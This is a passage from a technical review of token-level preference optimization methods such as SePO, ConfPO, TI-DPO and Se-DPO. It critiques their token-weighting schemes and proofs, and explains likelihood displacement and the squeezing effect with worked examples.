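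$$s = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_\theta}$$

and for the rejected answer the sign is reversed. The method keeps the top 40% of tokens and applies the ordinary DPO loss to them, with sums and with the reference model. High scores go to tokens of the chosen answer that the reference model finds more likely than the policy does, and to tokens of the rejected answer that it finds less likely. The idea is that these are the places where the policy still has something to learn.

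This only makes sense if the reference model is better than the policy. If the reference is the usual frozen copy of the policy, every score is zero at the first step and the ranking is arbitrary. Dong recommends using a larger model, or one of the same size already trained with DPO, and trained policies of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters with reference models of up to 33 billion. The policy then learns partly from the reference model, and Dong compares the method with knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A gain over plain DPO may therefore come as much from the better reference model as from the token mask.

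With a DPO-trained reference model, Dong's score is SePO's score with the policy in place of the small base model. Unlike SePO's score, it changes as the policy learns. Once the policy gives a chosen token as much probability as the reference model does, that token's score falls to zero and other tokens take its place.

Dong names two weaknesses of the selection: it depends on the quality of the reference model, and it scores tokens individually, ignoring how they work together. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that scores declined on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Training on 40% of the tokens evidently did not prevent this decline. Dong suspects that the cause is an excessive focus on subjective preferences and regards the problem as common to DPO-type methods, particularly SimPO.

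### Cost, timing and limits compared

| | SePO | ConfPO | Selective-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the choice | Effect of DPO on a small model's probability for the token | Policy's probability for the token | Gap between reference model and policy |
| Timing | Once, before the policy trains | At each training step | At each training step |
| Share of tokens kept | 30% in the main runs | About 40%, rising to 45–49% | 40% |
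| Models besides the policy | Base and oracle, before training only | None (a reference model in the DPO version) | Reference model, ideally a stronger one |

ConfPO's selection adds almost no computation, since any method of this family has to compute the token probabilities. SePO has to fine-tune a small model, train it with DPO and run two models over the whole dataset. It does this only once, and the resulting masks can serve several policies. The same TinyLLaMA oracle selected tokens for models with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reduction in GPU hours that Yang and colleagues report probably owes little to the mask itself, because the policy has to process all the tokens before a kept token to compute its probability, including those outside the loss. The reduction more likely comes from training the policy without a reference model, which SimPO and ConfPO also do.

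SePO's masks also require the policy to use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as the oracle. If the oracle's tokenizer treats "unhelpful" as one token and the policy's splits it in two, there is no obvious way to assign the oracle's single score to the policy's two tokens. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by taking both models from the same family, Pythia or LLaMA, and acknowledge that this significantly limits the method in practice. Selective-DPO has the same restriction because it compares two models' probabilities for the same token. ConfPO does not, but Yoon and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave open whether it works at other sizes.

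Zhao and colleagues found evidence that the important tokens change as a model trains. They selected the 20% of tokens whose implicit rewards were largest in magnitude, early in a DPO run and again at the end. The two sets overlapped by 56%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A mask fixed before training can therefore become outdated, and SePO's mask comes from training a different and usually much smaller model. This favours updating the selection during training, as ConfPO does. But Zhao and colleagues measured changes in implicit reward, while ConfPO selects tokens by the policy's confidence, which may change for reasons unrelated to preferences.

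## How TI-DPO weights tokens and adds a triplet loss

TI-DPO recomputes its token weights with the current policy at every training step, and its triplet loss depends on an answer that the policy generates. Unlike SePO and the main form of ConfPO, it keeps the reference model in the loss.

### From a gradient to a weight

The weights come from gradient attribution, a technique for estimating how strongly each part of a model's input affects its output. For each chosen or rejected answer, Yang and colleagues proceed in five steps:

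1. They run the policy over the text and take the largest logit at the final position. A logit is the raw score of a possible next token, before the softmax.
2. They compute the gradient of this logit with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input.
3. They add up the absolute values of the gradient's components (the L1 norm). The sum is large if a small change to the token would change the logit a lot.
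4. They normalise these scores within the answer.
5. They mix each score with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over positions that peaks in the middle of the answer.

For a token at position $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens, with embedding $e_t$, this gives

$$I_t = \Big\|\nabla_{e_t} \max_v z_T(v)\Big\|_1, \qquad w_t = \lambda\,\tilde I_t + (1-\lambda)\,P_t, \qquad P_t \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-T/2)^2}{2\,(T/4)^2}\right)$$

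where $z_T(v)$ is the final-position logit of the vocabulary item $v$ and $\tilde I_t$ is the normalised score. In the listed settings $\lambda$ is 0.7, so the gradient supplies 70% of the mixture and the prior 30%. The standard deviation of the prior is a quarter of the answer's length. In an answer of 200 tokens, the prior at tokens 50 and 150 is 61% of its peak, and at the two ends it is 14%.

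The weights then enter the DPO loss as coefficients. If $\rho_t(y)$ stands for the log-ratio between policy and reference model at the $t$-th token of answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t} w_t^{w}\,\rho_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_{t} w_t^{l}\,\rho_t(y_l)\right)\right]$$

When every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. A token with weight 0.2 receives a gradient one fifth as large as DPO would give it for the same pair and margin. The paper's gradient formula treats the weights as constants, so training changes them only by changing the policy.

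### The triplet loss

Triplet losses come from work on embeddings, where they train a model to place an item (the anchor) closer to a similar item than to a dissimilar one. In TI-DPO the anchor is an answer $y_a$ that the current policy generates for the same prompt. The loss compares the three answers position by position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{triplet}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \sum_t \big(\rho_t(y_a)-\rho_t(y_w)\big)^2 - \sum_t \big(\rho_t(y_a)-\rho_t(y_l)\big)^2 + m\right)\right]$$

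The first sum is the distance from the anchor to the chosen answer, and the second is the distance from the anchor to the rejected answer. The triplet loss is zero when the second distance exceeds the first by at least the margin $m$. Suppose each answer has three tokens. The log-ratios are 0.1, 0 and 0.2 for the anchor, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for the chosen answer, and −0.3, 0 and −0.1 for the rejected answer. The distances are then 0.11 and 0.25, so with a margin of 0.2 the loss is $0.11 - 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.06$. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_w + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{triplet}}$, with $\gamma = 0.1$ in the listed settings.

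To capture degrees of preference, Yang and colleagues treat the anchor as an answer of intermediate quality, but the procedure doesn't check its quality. A strong policy may generate an answer better than the chosen one, and the loss still treats it as intermediate.

The distances compare how much training has changed the probability of the first token in each answer, then the second, and so on, so they do not measure whether the answers resemble each other. If training has doubled the probability of "Based" at the start of the chosen answer and of "According" at the start of the anchor, the distance at that position is zero. It would also be zero if the anchor began with "Never" and training had doubled the probability of that token. At the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The triplet loss then equals $m$, but its gradient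 is zero, so it has no effect until the other loss has changed the policy.

In the paper's derivation, the gradient of the triplet loss passes through all three answers, so it is also incomplete to describe the loss as pulling the policy's output towards the chosen answer. If the chosen answer's log-ratio at some position is 0.4 and the anchor's is 0.1, the squared difference shrinks when the anchor's rises or when the chosen answer's falls. Lowering the chosen answer's log-ratio works against the weighted DPO loss. And since DPO-type training often makes chosen answers less likely than they were under the reference model, the anchor may be drawn towards negative log-ratios. The policy would then learn to make its own answer less likely because the chosen answer had become less likely. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the two losses balance, and the effect could be small with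 $\gamma = 0.1$, but the triplet loss still doesn't replace a penalty on drift.

### Cost and released code

Computing the weights takes an additional backward pass through the model for each answer. Yang and colleagues put the total training time at about twice DPO's and describe this as a deliberate trade for accuracy and control. The longer training time is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they call the method more "computationally efficient" than DPO and other methods. Generating the anchor answers also adds time, because a model writes text one token at a time but can process an existing answer in a single pass. Once trained, the model generates text at the usual speed.

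The GitHub user gracefulning published the code as *Token-importance Direct Preference Optimization (TIDPO)*. Its documentation describes a loss with an extra penalty taken from TDPO, another token-level variant of DPO. The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token predictions, and compares this divergence along the rejected answer with that along the chosen one. The code blocks the gradient through the chosen answer, so the penalty's direct effect is to keep the policy's predictions near the reference model's along the rejected answer. The paper's list of settings also includes a weight for this penalty, which suggests that the reported models used it. If TI-DPO keeps skills better than DPO does, part of the improvement could come from this penalty rather than from the token weights or the triplet loss.

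The default settings differ from those in the paper:

| Setting | Yang and colleagues | Code defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gradient score, $\lambda$ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the prior | $T/4$ | $T/8$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight of the triplet loss, $\gamma$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight of the TDPO penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The documentation describes the default settings as suitable for quick checks and recommends searching over settings to reach the paper's results. If $\lambda$ has the same role in the code as in the paper, running the code unchanged means training with weights that depend mostly on position.

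### What the weights measure

TI-DPO differentiates the model's highest logit for the token after the answer. A token therefore gets a high weight if changing it would strongly affect that prediction, which is often only about how to end the text. The calculation doesn't use the human preference labels, so swapping chosen and rejected would leave the weights unchanged at the start of training, as it would with ConfPO's mask. The L1 norm discards the gradient's sign, so the weights don't distinguish tokens that raise the logit from tokens that lower it.

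The first version of the paper, from May 2025, started with the gradient of the reward, which is a more suitable target. It then replaced the reward with DPO's log-ratio and dropped the reference model from the gradient on the basis that it is fixed. This is a mistake, because only the reference model's weights are fixed, and its output still changes with the input embeddings. Without the reference model, the gradient shows only what affects the policy's confidence in its text. The current version differentiates the final logit instead, which also comes only from the policy.

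Yang and colleagues argue that the weights would help to expose stereotypes in the training data, because a model that reinforced a stereotype would give the biased word a high weight. This would follow if the weights tracked what the training reinforces. But the gradient can give a low weight to a pronoun that has little influence on the token after the answer, however biased its use is.

The Gaussian prior adds a different problem because it gives more weight to tokens near the middle, whatever they are. In a worked arithmetic problem, the decisive number usually comes at the end, where the prior is lowest, and in a refusal the decisive words usually come at the beginning. The prior may still help to steady noisy gradient scores, which is its purpose according to the code's documentation. In a sensitivity test, the prior alone ($\lambda = 0$) scored only 1.2 points lower on GSM8K than the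 mixture with $\lambda = 0.7$, so the gradient scores add little there.

The current formula could not have produced the weights in one of the published case studies, though the weights in these studies seem to pick out meaningful words. For the prompt "I have a headache, what should I do?", the rejected answer is "Don't worry, you can just take some painkillers casually, it should be fine." The listed weights are 0.91 for "painkillers", 1.00 for "casually" and 0.97 for "fine", while most of the other words are below 0.10. If the gradient score and the prior each had a maximum of 1, "fine", the last of 13 words, could have a weight of at most about 0.75. "Some", in the middle, would get at least 0.30 from the prior alone, yet its listed weight is 0.05. If the weights instead added up to 1 over the answer, at most one could exceed 0.9.

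The case study is probably older than the formula. The May 2025 version lists the same numbers. That version had no prior and rescaled the scores so that the highest became 1 and the lowest 0. The examples are therefore weak evidence of the weights that the current method assigns.

The code's documentation does not specify the scale either, only that the scores are normalised "for stable training". The scale matters because weights that add up to 1 over 200 tokens average 0.005, which would make the gradient from a pair about 200 times smaller than DPO's with the same $\beta$ at the start of training.

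### Lemma 1 and Theorem 2

To support the design, Yang and colleagues state that the weighted reward margin has a lower variance than DPO's (Lemma 1) and that TI-DPO's loss is lower than DPO's (Theorem 2).

Suppose the noise in the log-ratios is independent across tokens, with variance $\sigma_t^2$ for token $t$. The noise then has variance $\sum_t\sigma_t^2$ in DPO's sum and $\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2$ in the weighted sum. If all weights lie between 0 and 1, the second cannot be larger than the first. This would also be true of random weights in that range, or of a weight of one half for every token, so the lower variance gives no evidence that TI-DPO's weights identify important tokens.

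The step from lower variance to lower loss depends on the shape of the loss. The function $f(M) = -\log\sigma(M)$ is convex in the margin $M$, so variation around the mean raises the average loss. For small variations,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(M)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f''(\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

where $\mu$ is the average margin. The step is only approximate, because two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different average losses. It also fails if weighting lowers the average margin too much. Take margins with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for which the approximate loss is 0.41. Halving every weight reduces the variance to 0.25 but also the mean to 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.50. For Theorem 2 to hold, the weights have to remove noise without removing much of the margin, and this requires some relation between the weights and the preference. Gradient attribution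 does not provide it.

The May 2025 version tried to establish such a relation. Instead of the variance result, it had a lemma stating that the average weighted margin is larger than the average DPO margin. The lemma assumed that weights rise with reward in chosen answers and fall with reward in rejected ones, but the way the weights are calculated doesn't ensure this. The proof also replaced the individual weights with their sum. For two tokens with weights of 0.8 and rewards of 1, the weighted total is 1.6, but the proof's inequality requires at least $1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$. The proof of the theorem that followed also fails, because it applied Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction.

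Even a correct proof of Theorem 2 would not show that TI-DPO trains a better model. The two methods have different loss functions, and one loss can be lower because of scale alone. For example, a model with a margin of 1 on a preference pair has a loss of 0.31 on that pair. Doubling all the token weights raises the margin to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing the model. The same objection applies to the paper's comparison of training losses over three epochs, in which TI-DPO's loss was consistently lower. A model can also start to over-optimise while its training loss is still falling. The result also does not show that a model retains its other abilities, since both losses are averages over preference pairs and a model can reduce either one while getting worse at arithmetic.

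### Other sources of token weights

TIS-DPO (2024) derives its token weights from two contrastive models, one more likely to produce good answers and the other bad ones. Developers can create them by giving one model opposite prompts, by fine-tuning separate copies on chosen and rejected answers, or by running DPO once normally and once with the labels reversed. The gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to a token determines its weight. This resembles SePO's oracle score, but TIS-DPO uses it as a coefficient rather than to build a mask. Yang and colleagues object that such weights become biased when the contrastive models behave inconsistently or miss subtle differences in preference. That's a fair criticism, but when the models are created by fine-tuning or DPO, TIS-DPO's weights at least depend on which answer people preferred. TI-DPO doesn't need the two extra models,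 but its weights don't depend on that preference.

Se-DPO, from August 2026, takes its weights from the policy's implicit reward as training proceeds. Zhao and colleagues start from the objective that underlies DPO and let the strength $\beta_t$ of the KL penalty vary by token. The token's implicit reward then has the coefficient $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, which they call its credit. A token with a high weight has a weaker penalty, so the policy may move further from the reference model there. The derivation is approximate because DPO depends on the normalising factor $Z(x)$ being the same for both answers, but token-level penalties give each position its own factor, and these generally do not cancel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other token-level losses rely on similar approximations.

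Their Proposition 1 asks which credits minimise the variance of the margin, and the answer is

$$c_t^* \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t^*$ is the token's true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the noise in its estimate. If two tokens have equally large rewards but one estimate has four times the noise variance, that token gets a quarter of the credit. Unlike the variance argument for TI-DPO, the proposition holds the total signal $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ fixed, so shrinking all the weights doesn't count as an improvement. However, the constraint adds up magnitudes. In the margin itself, positive and negative rewards offset each other, and the average margin can still change.

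Since the true rewards and noise are unknown, a small neural network computes each credit from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's entropy. The method then rescales the credits in each answer to an average of 1. Zhao and colleagues say that the network could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking every credit towards zero. Shrinking the credits would lower the loss only for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while enlarging them would lower it where the margin is already positive. Rescaling prevents both and keeps the overall strength of training even. In the May 2025 version of TI-DPO, weights lay mostly between about 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and between 0.6 and 0.8 on IFEval, so that version would train less strongly on some kinds of text than on others.

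The network learns its credits from the preference loss, together with the policy, so the credits reflect what helps to fit the training pairs and are not an independent measure of token importance. They also change a lot during training. In a separate run, the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training overlapped by only 34% with the top 20% at the end.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a case against fixed weights in general. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.2% for a version with frozen credits and 40.8% for DPO. But the frozen version fixed its credits at the end of the warm-up phase, by default the first 4% of training, when the implicit rewards are least informative. The result is not evidence against SePO, whose oracle finishes training before it scores tokens. TI-DPO and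 ConfPO also recompute their weights or masks during training, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that all earlier methods are static.

The method is also sensitive to warm-up length. On a 3-billion-parameter model, extending the warm-up from 4% to 20% of training lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.8% to 22.8%, slightly below DPO's 23.2%.

Se-DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 20 points, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.9 before preference training to 6.9. DPO raised the MT-Bench score to 8.2. With labels from a second reward model, PairRM, Se-DPO still lowered the score, to 7.4. Yet with ArmoRM labels, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on the MT-Bench questions rose from 27.5% to 40.0%. This could happen if many answers improved a little while others became much worse. Zhao and colleagues leave the discrepancy to future work. MT-Bench scores don't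 identify which skills suffered, if any did, but the drop is a reason not to treat a higher win rate as evidence that a model has retained its skills.

Other methods derive token importance from comparing the two answers. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, match tokens in the chosen answer with tokens in the rejected one and emphasise pairs that are related in meaning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, prompt the model to judge which answer is better and use its attention (how it internally weights earlier text) to see which tokens it draws on. This requires two extra forward passes per example but no additional model. Huang and colleagues criticise position-based weights as not robust, an objection that also applies to TI-DPO's prior.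 Their target seems better chosen than TI-DPO's final logit, since the model is at least comparing the answers when they read off the weights.

*GAW-PO* (2026) comes closest to identifying which updates do harm. It treats the chosen answer as DPO does, but gives each token of the rejected answer a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights where penalising the token would probably interfere with preferred behaviour. For instance, if a rejected answer contains a correct intermediate step, DPO penalises that step along with the error, whereas a suitable weight could reduce or remove the penalty on the step. No token receives a larger penalty than under DPO. However, preferred behaviour is defined by the chosen answers, so a skill that is never used in the preference data does not affect the weights.

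## Does leaving a token out of the loss protect a skill?

Masking a token removes its own contribution to training, and giving it a low weight shrinks that contribution, but neither is enough to protect a skill. To keep its arithmetic, a model must still give the right digits a high probability when asked for a sum, and most sums it could be asked for are not in the preference data. The argument that selecting tokens still helps is about KL divergence. Yoon and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for ConfPO's results, and Yang and colleagues state it as a theorem about TI-DPO.

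### The KL-budget argument

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between policy and reference model splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the total KL divergence from the starting model is limited, changes to tokens that don't affect quality leave less for the tokens that do. With a limit of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), for example, DPO might use 4 on phrasing that readers don't care about. A method that left the phrasing alone could use all 10 on content, or it could make the same content changes as DPO with a total of 6. Only the second option would help retention, because the model would stay closer to where it started.

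ConfPO did better than SimPO when Yoon and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence, but they say only that the improvement "could be attributed" to token selection.

The argument also has a gap, because the formula averages over text that the policy writes, while a mask applies to tokens in the dataset's answers. Leaving commas out of the loss reduces KL divergence only if the policy's probabilities for commas then change less in its own writing.

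### TI-DPO's Theorem 3

Theorem 3 of the TI-DPO paper is the fullest statement of the argument. It compares the best policy under DPO's loss with the best policy under TI-DPO's, given the same total KL divergence $K$, and concludes that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{TI-DPO}}}[r^*] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}[r^*] + \delta, \qquad \delta > 0$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. The proof assumes that a few critical tokens in each answer determine this reward and that the many other tokens don't affect it. DPO learns a reward for whole answers, so it picks up accidental correlations and spends at least some amount $\epsilon$ of its KL divergence on non-critical tokens. TI-DPO is supposed to give those tokens weights near zero, which leaves them at the reference model's probabilities and frees nearly all of $K$ for the critical ones. The highest achievable reward $f$ increases with the divergence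 spent on critical tokens, so the gain is $\delta = f(K) - f(K-\epsilon)$.

The assumption of near-zero weights conflicts with the method, because the Gaussian prior gives every token a positive weight. If the prior sums to 1 over the answer, as the gradient scores do, a token with a gradient score of zero still gets about half the average weight in the middle of a long answer and about 7% of the average at either end. Yang and colleagues print the prior's formula without this normalisation. In a 200-token answer, the printed formula adds 0.3 to a middle token's weight, while the gradient scores add 0.0035 on average, so the weights depend almost entirely on position.

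The claim that DPO is wasteful is also weaker than it looks. DPO's formula is derived from the problem of maximising reward under a KL penalty, so with the correct reward, no policy at the same KL divergence can get more reward than DPO's optimum. TI-DPO can therefore improve on DPO only to the extent that DPO has learned the wrong reward from noisy or limited data. Such errors are realistic, but the proof assumes that DPO makes them and that TI-DPO, whose weights don't depend on the preference labels, does not.

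Even if every assumption held, the theorem would be about reward, not retention. It compares two policies that have moved the same total distance from the reference model, with TI-DPO's movement concentrated on the critical tokens, which in a worked arithmetic problem are the digits. An argument for better retention would have to show that TI-DPO reaches the same reward with less divergence, and nothing in TI-DPO's loss stops training once it reaches a given reward.

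### Tokens share the model's parameters

The main objection applies to every method that masks or weights tokens. A language model has no separate parameters for each token in each context, so training on one token changes the probabilities of others. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of token $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and $a_j$ the coefficient of token $j$ in a training step, positive in a chosen answer and negative in a rejected one. After a small step with learning rate $\eta$,

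$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) \approx \eta\sum_j a_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

Masking a token sets $a_i$ to zero. This removes the token's effect on itself, $a_i\|g_i\|^2$, but every token still in the loss continues to affect it, and no term in the loss keeps its probability from changing.

When the policy is confident about a token, masking that token may remove a smaller effect than the kept tokens still have on it. Suppose the masked token's gradient has length 0.1, a kept token's gradient has length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.2. With equal coefficients, the masked token's effect on itself would have been proportional to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while the kept token's effect on it is proportional to 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02. An answer contains many kept tokens, and their effects can partly cancel because chosen and rejected answers push in opposite directions, but they don't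 necessarily do so.

In the model's output layer, the inner product has a simple form:

$$\langle e_{y_i}-p_i,\; e_{y_j}-p_j\rangle\,\langle h_i, h_j\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next-token distribution $p$, and $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use terms of this kind to analyse DPO in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that over 99% of the inner products between hidden states from different answers were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Lowering the probability of a wrong "1" in a rejected answer therefore tends to lower the probability of a correct "1" elsewhere, at least through this layer.

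Text that never appears in the preference data, like a masked token, contributes nothing to the loss, but its probability can still change during training. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO and a term that raises the likelihood of chosen answers. On a test of sorting queries into five labels, a format absent from the pairs, the log-probability of the correct labels fell by 1.47 nats per token, so each token was on average about 23% as likely as before, and accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. The damage was much smaller on a test of extracting fields from text, which also had no matching pairs. There the log-probability fell by only 0.15 nats per token and accuracy barely changed.

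The one direct benefit of masking is that it stops the loss from pushing down the probability of many correct tokens in a rejected answer. ConfPO leaves out the tokens that the policy is confident about, and SePO leaves out 70% of the answer. In a chosen answer, masking is a disadvantage because the loss no longer directly raises the probability of the correct tokens it omits.

ConfPO's mask also changes as token probabilities change during training. If a confident token's probability falls below the answer's average, the token enters the loss the next time a similar passage comes up. Training then raises its probability if the answer is the chosen one, which mildly counteracts the drop, and lowers it further if the answer is the rejected one. SePO's mask is fixed, so it has neither effect.

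### One answer under three rules

A made-up chosen answer of five tokens shows how much the selection rules can differ. ConfPO uses the policy's probabilities, SePO uses the oracle scores (here with $k = 40\%$), and TI-DPO uses the gradient scores mixed with a normalised prior at $\lambda = 0.7$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability (mean 0.63) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
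| ConfPO | drops | keeps | drops | keeps | drops |
| Oracle score | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| SePO | drops | drops | keeps | keeps | drops |
| Gradient score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| TI-DPO weight | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The SePO and ConfPO masks both keep only token 4 and drop token 5, which TI-DPO weights most heavily. If token 5 is the correct result of a sum, SePO and ConfPO do not directly raise its probability, while TI-DPO raises it more strongly than that of any other token. If the same token were in a rejected answer with the same scores, TI-DPO would lower its probability the most. If the prior were not normalised, token 3 would have the largest weight, at 0.44, ahead of token 5 at 0.36.

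ConfPO also divides by the number of tokens it keeps, so tokens 2 and 4 each get a coefficient of $\beta/2$, which is 2.5 times the $\beta/5$ that SimPO would give each of the five tokens. The dropped tokens have the smallest gradients, so dropping them removes little from the update. The average gradient size, roughly measured by $1-p$, is 0.37 over all five tokens and 0.75 over the two that ConfPO keeps. If the gradients point in similar directions, ConfPO would change the model about twice as much per step as SimPO with the same $\beta$.

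ConfPO's lower $\beta$ can offset this. When the mask keeps 40% of the tokens, the $\beta$ of 1.0 used for the Llama models gives each kept token the same coefficient as SimPO with a $\beta$ of 2.5, the top of SimPO's recommended range. For Mistral-Base, which uses a $\beta$ of 1.5, the equivalent is 3.75, so each kept token has a larger coefficient than it would under SimPO. The higher target margins counteract this offset. For a pair whose two averages are equal, the weight in the gradient is 62% of the maximum with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 88% with $\gamma = 2$, the value for Llama-3-Base.

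### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of chosen answers falls along with the preference loss. The lost probability goes to other answers. They call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They first showed this by fine-tuning models on the chosen answers and then running DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen and rejected answers were each a single token. The probability of the chosen token fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

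The explanation lies in the output layer, which holds a vector for each token. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction can point towards unrelated tokens, or even tokens with the opposite meaning.

For longer answers, the similarity of hidden states matters as well. Razin and colleagues measure it with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

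$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k} h^{l}_{k}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_{k} h^{w}_{k}\Big\|^2$$

where $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the $k$-th tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen answers fell. In groups with low scores it rose.

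Displacement can weaken a behaviour that the training was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for the Llama model and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the Gemma model, with similar drops on prompts held out from training. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may be harmless in many other settings.

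A masked loss can hide displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. In the five-token answer, suppose training raises the tokens that ConfPO kept, token 2 from 0.20 to 0.30 and token 4 from 0.30 to 0.40, while tokens 1, 3 and 5 fall to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. The probability of the whole answer drops from 4.1% to 2.5%, and SimPO's average log-probability falls from −0.64 to −0.74. ConfPO's rule now keeps tokens 2, 3 and 4, so its average rises from −1.41 to −0.94, as if the chosen answer had improved. SePO's average over tokens 3 and 4 falls from −0.71 to −0.80, so its loss would reflect this decline, but not one confined to tokens 1, 2 and 5.

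Masks can also change how training affects tokens that both answers share. If two answers start with the same words, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those words cancel exactly. ConfPO's pushes nearly cancel when the mask keeps similar numbers of tokens in both answers. SePO keeps high-scoring tokens in the chosen answer and low-scoring tokens in the rejected one, so it will rarely keep a shared opening word in both. It can then change the probability of such a word even though the preference has no bearing on it.

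The reference model in DPO's loss does not prevent displacement either, since Razin and colleagues observed it with ordinary DPO. But it affects how far a pair can shift the policy. For example, two 200-token answers might have average log-probabilities of −1.5 for the chosen one and −0.5 for the rejected one. DPO starts from a margin of zero whatever these values are. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in the gradient falls to a quarter of the maximum once the two log-ratios differ by 11 nats. SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ first has to reverse the model's ranking, so the same reduction requires a total shift of about 360 nats. SePO and ConfPO behave like SimPO in this respect for the tokens they keep. In practice, the learning rate is small enough that training ends far short of such a shift.

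### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the squeezing effect to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. When training lowers the probability of an answer that was already improbable, most of that probability moves to whatever was already most likely, and other answers can become less likely too.

The effect follows from the softmax. Lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the leading token gains the most. With three possible tokens and one step of size 1 on the raw scores, the probabilities change as follows:

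| | Before | After lowering C | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 70% | 81% | 58% |
| Token B | 25% | 18% | 36% |
| Token C | 5% | 1% | 6% |

When the training step lowers the probability of the improbable token C, the probability of token B also falls, although the loss didn't penalise B. When the step lowers the probability of the leading token A, B and C both become more probable.

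At the first position where two answers differ, the upward push on the chosen token offsets the effect. After that, the two answers have different preceding text, so the rejected answer's tokens receive only the downward push. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), this drains probability from every response except the most confident one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the downward pushes make models more prone to repeat themselves. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected answer can remain disproportionately large.

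This is a potential problem for ConfPO, which keeps the improbable tokens of the rejected answer and drops the probable ones, so it concentrates the downward push where squeezing should be strongest. SePO selects tokens by the oracle's scores, which have no fixed relation to the policy's probabilities, so the theory makes no clear prediction for it. Yoon and colleagues report win rates and reward accuracy but not the log-probabilities of chosen answers, which would show whether squeezing affects ConfPO.

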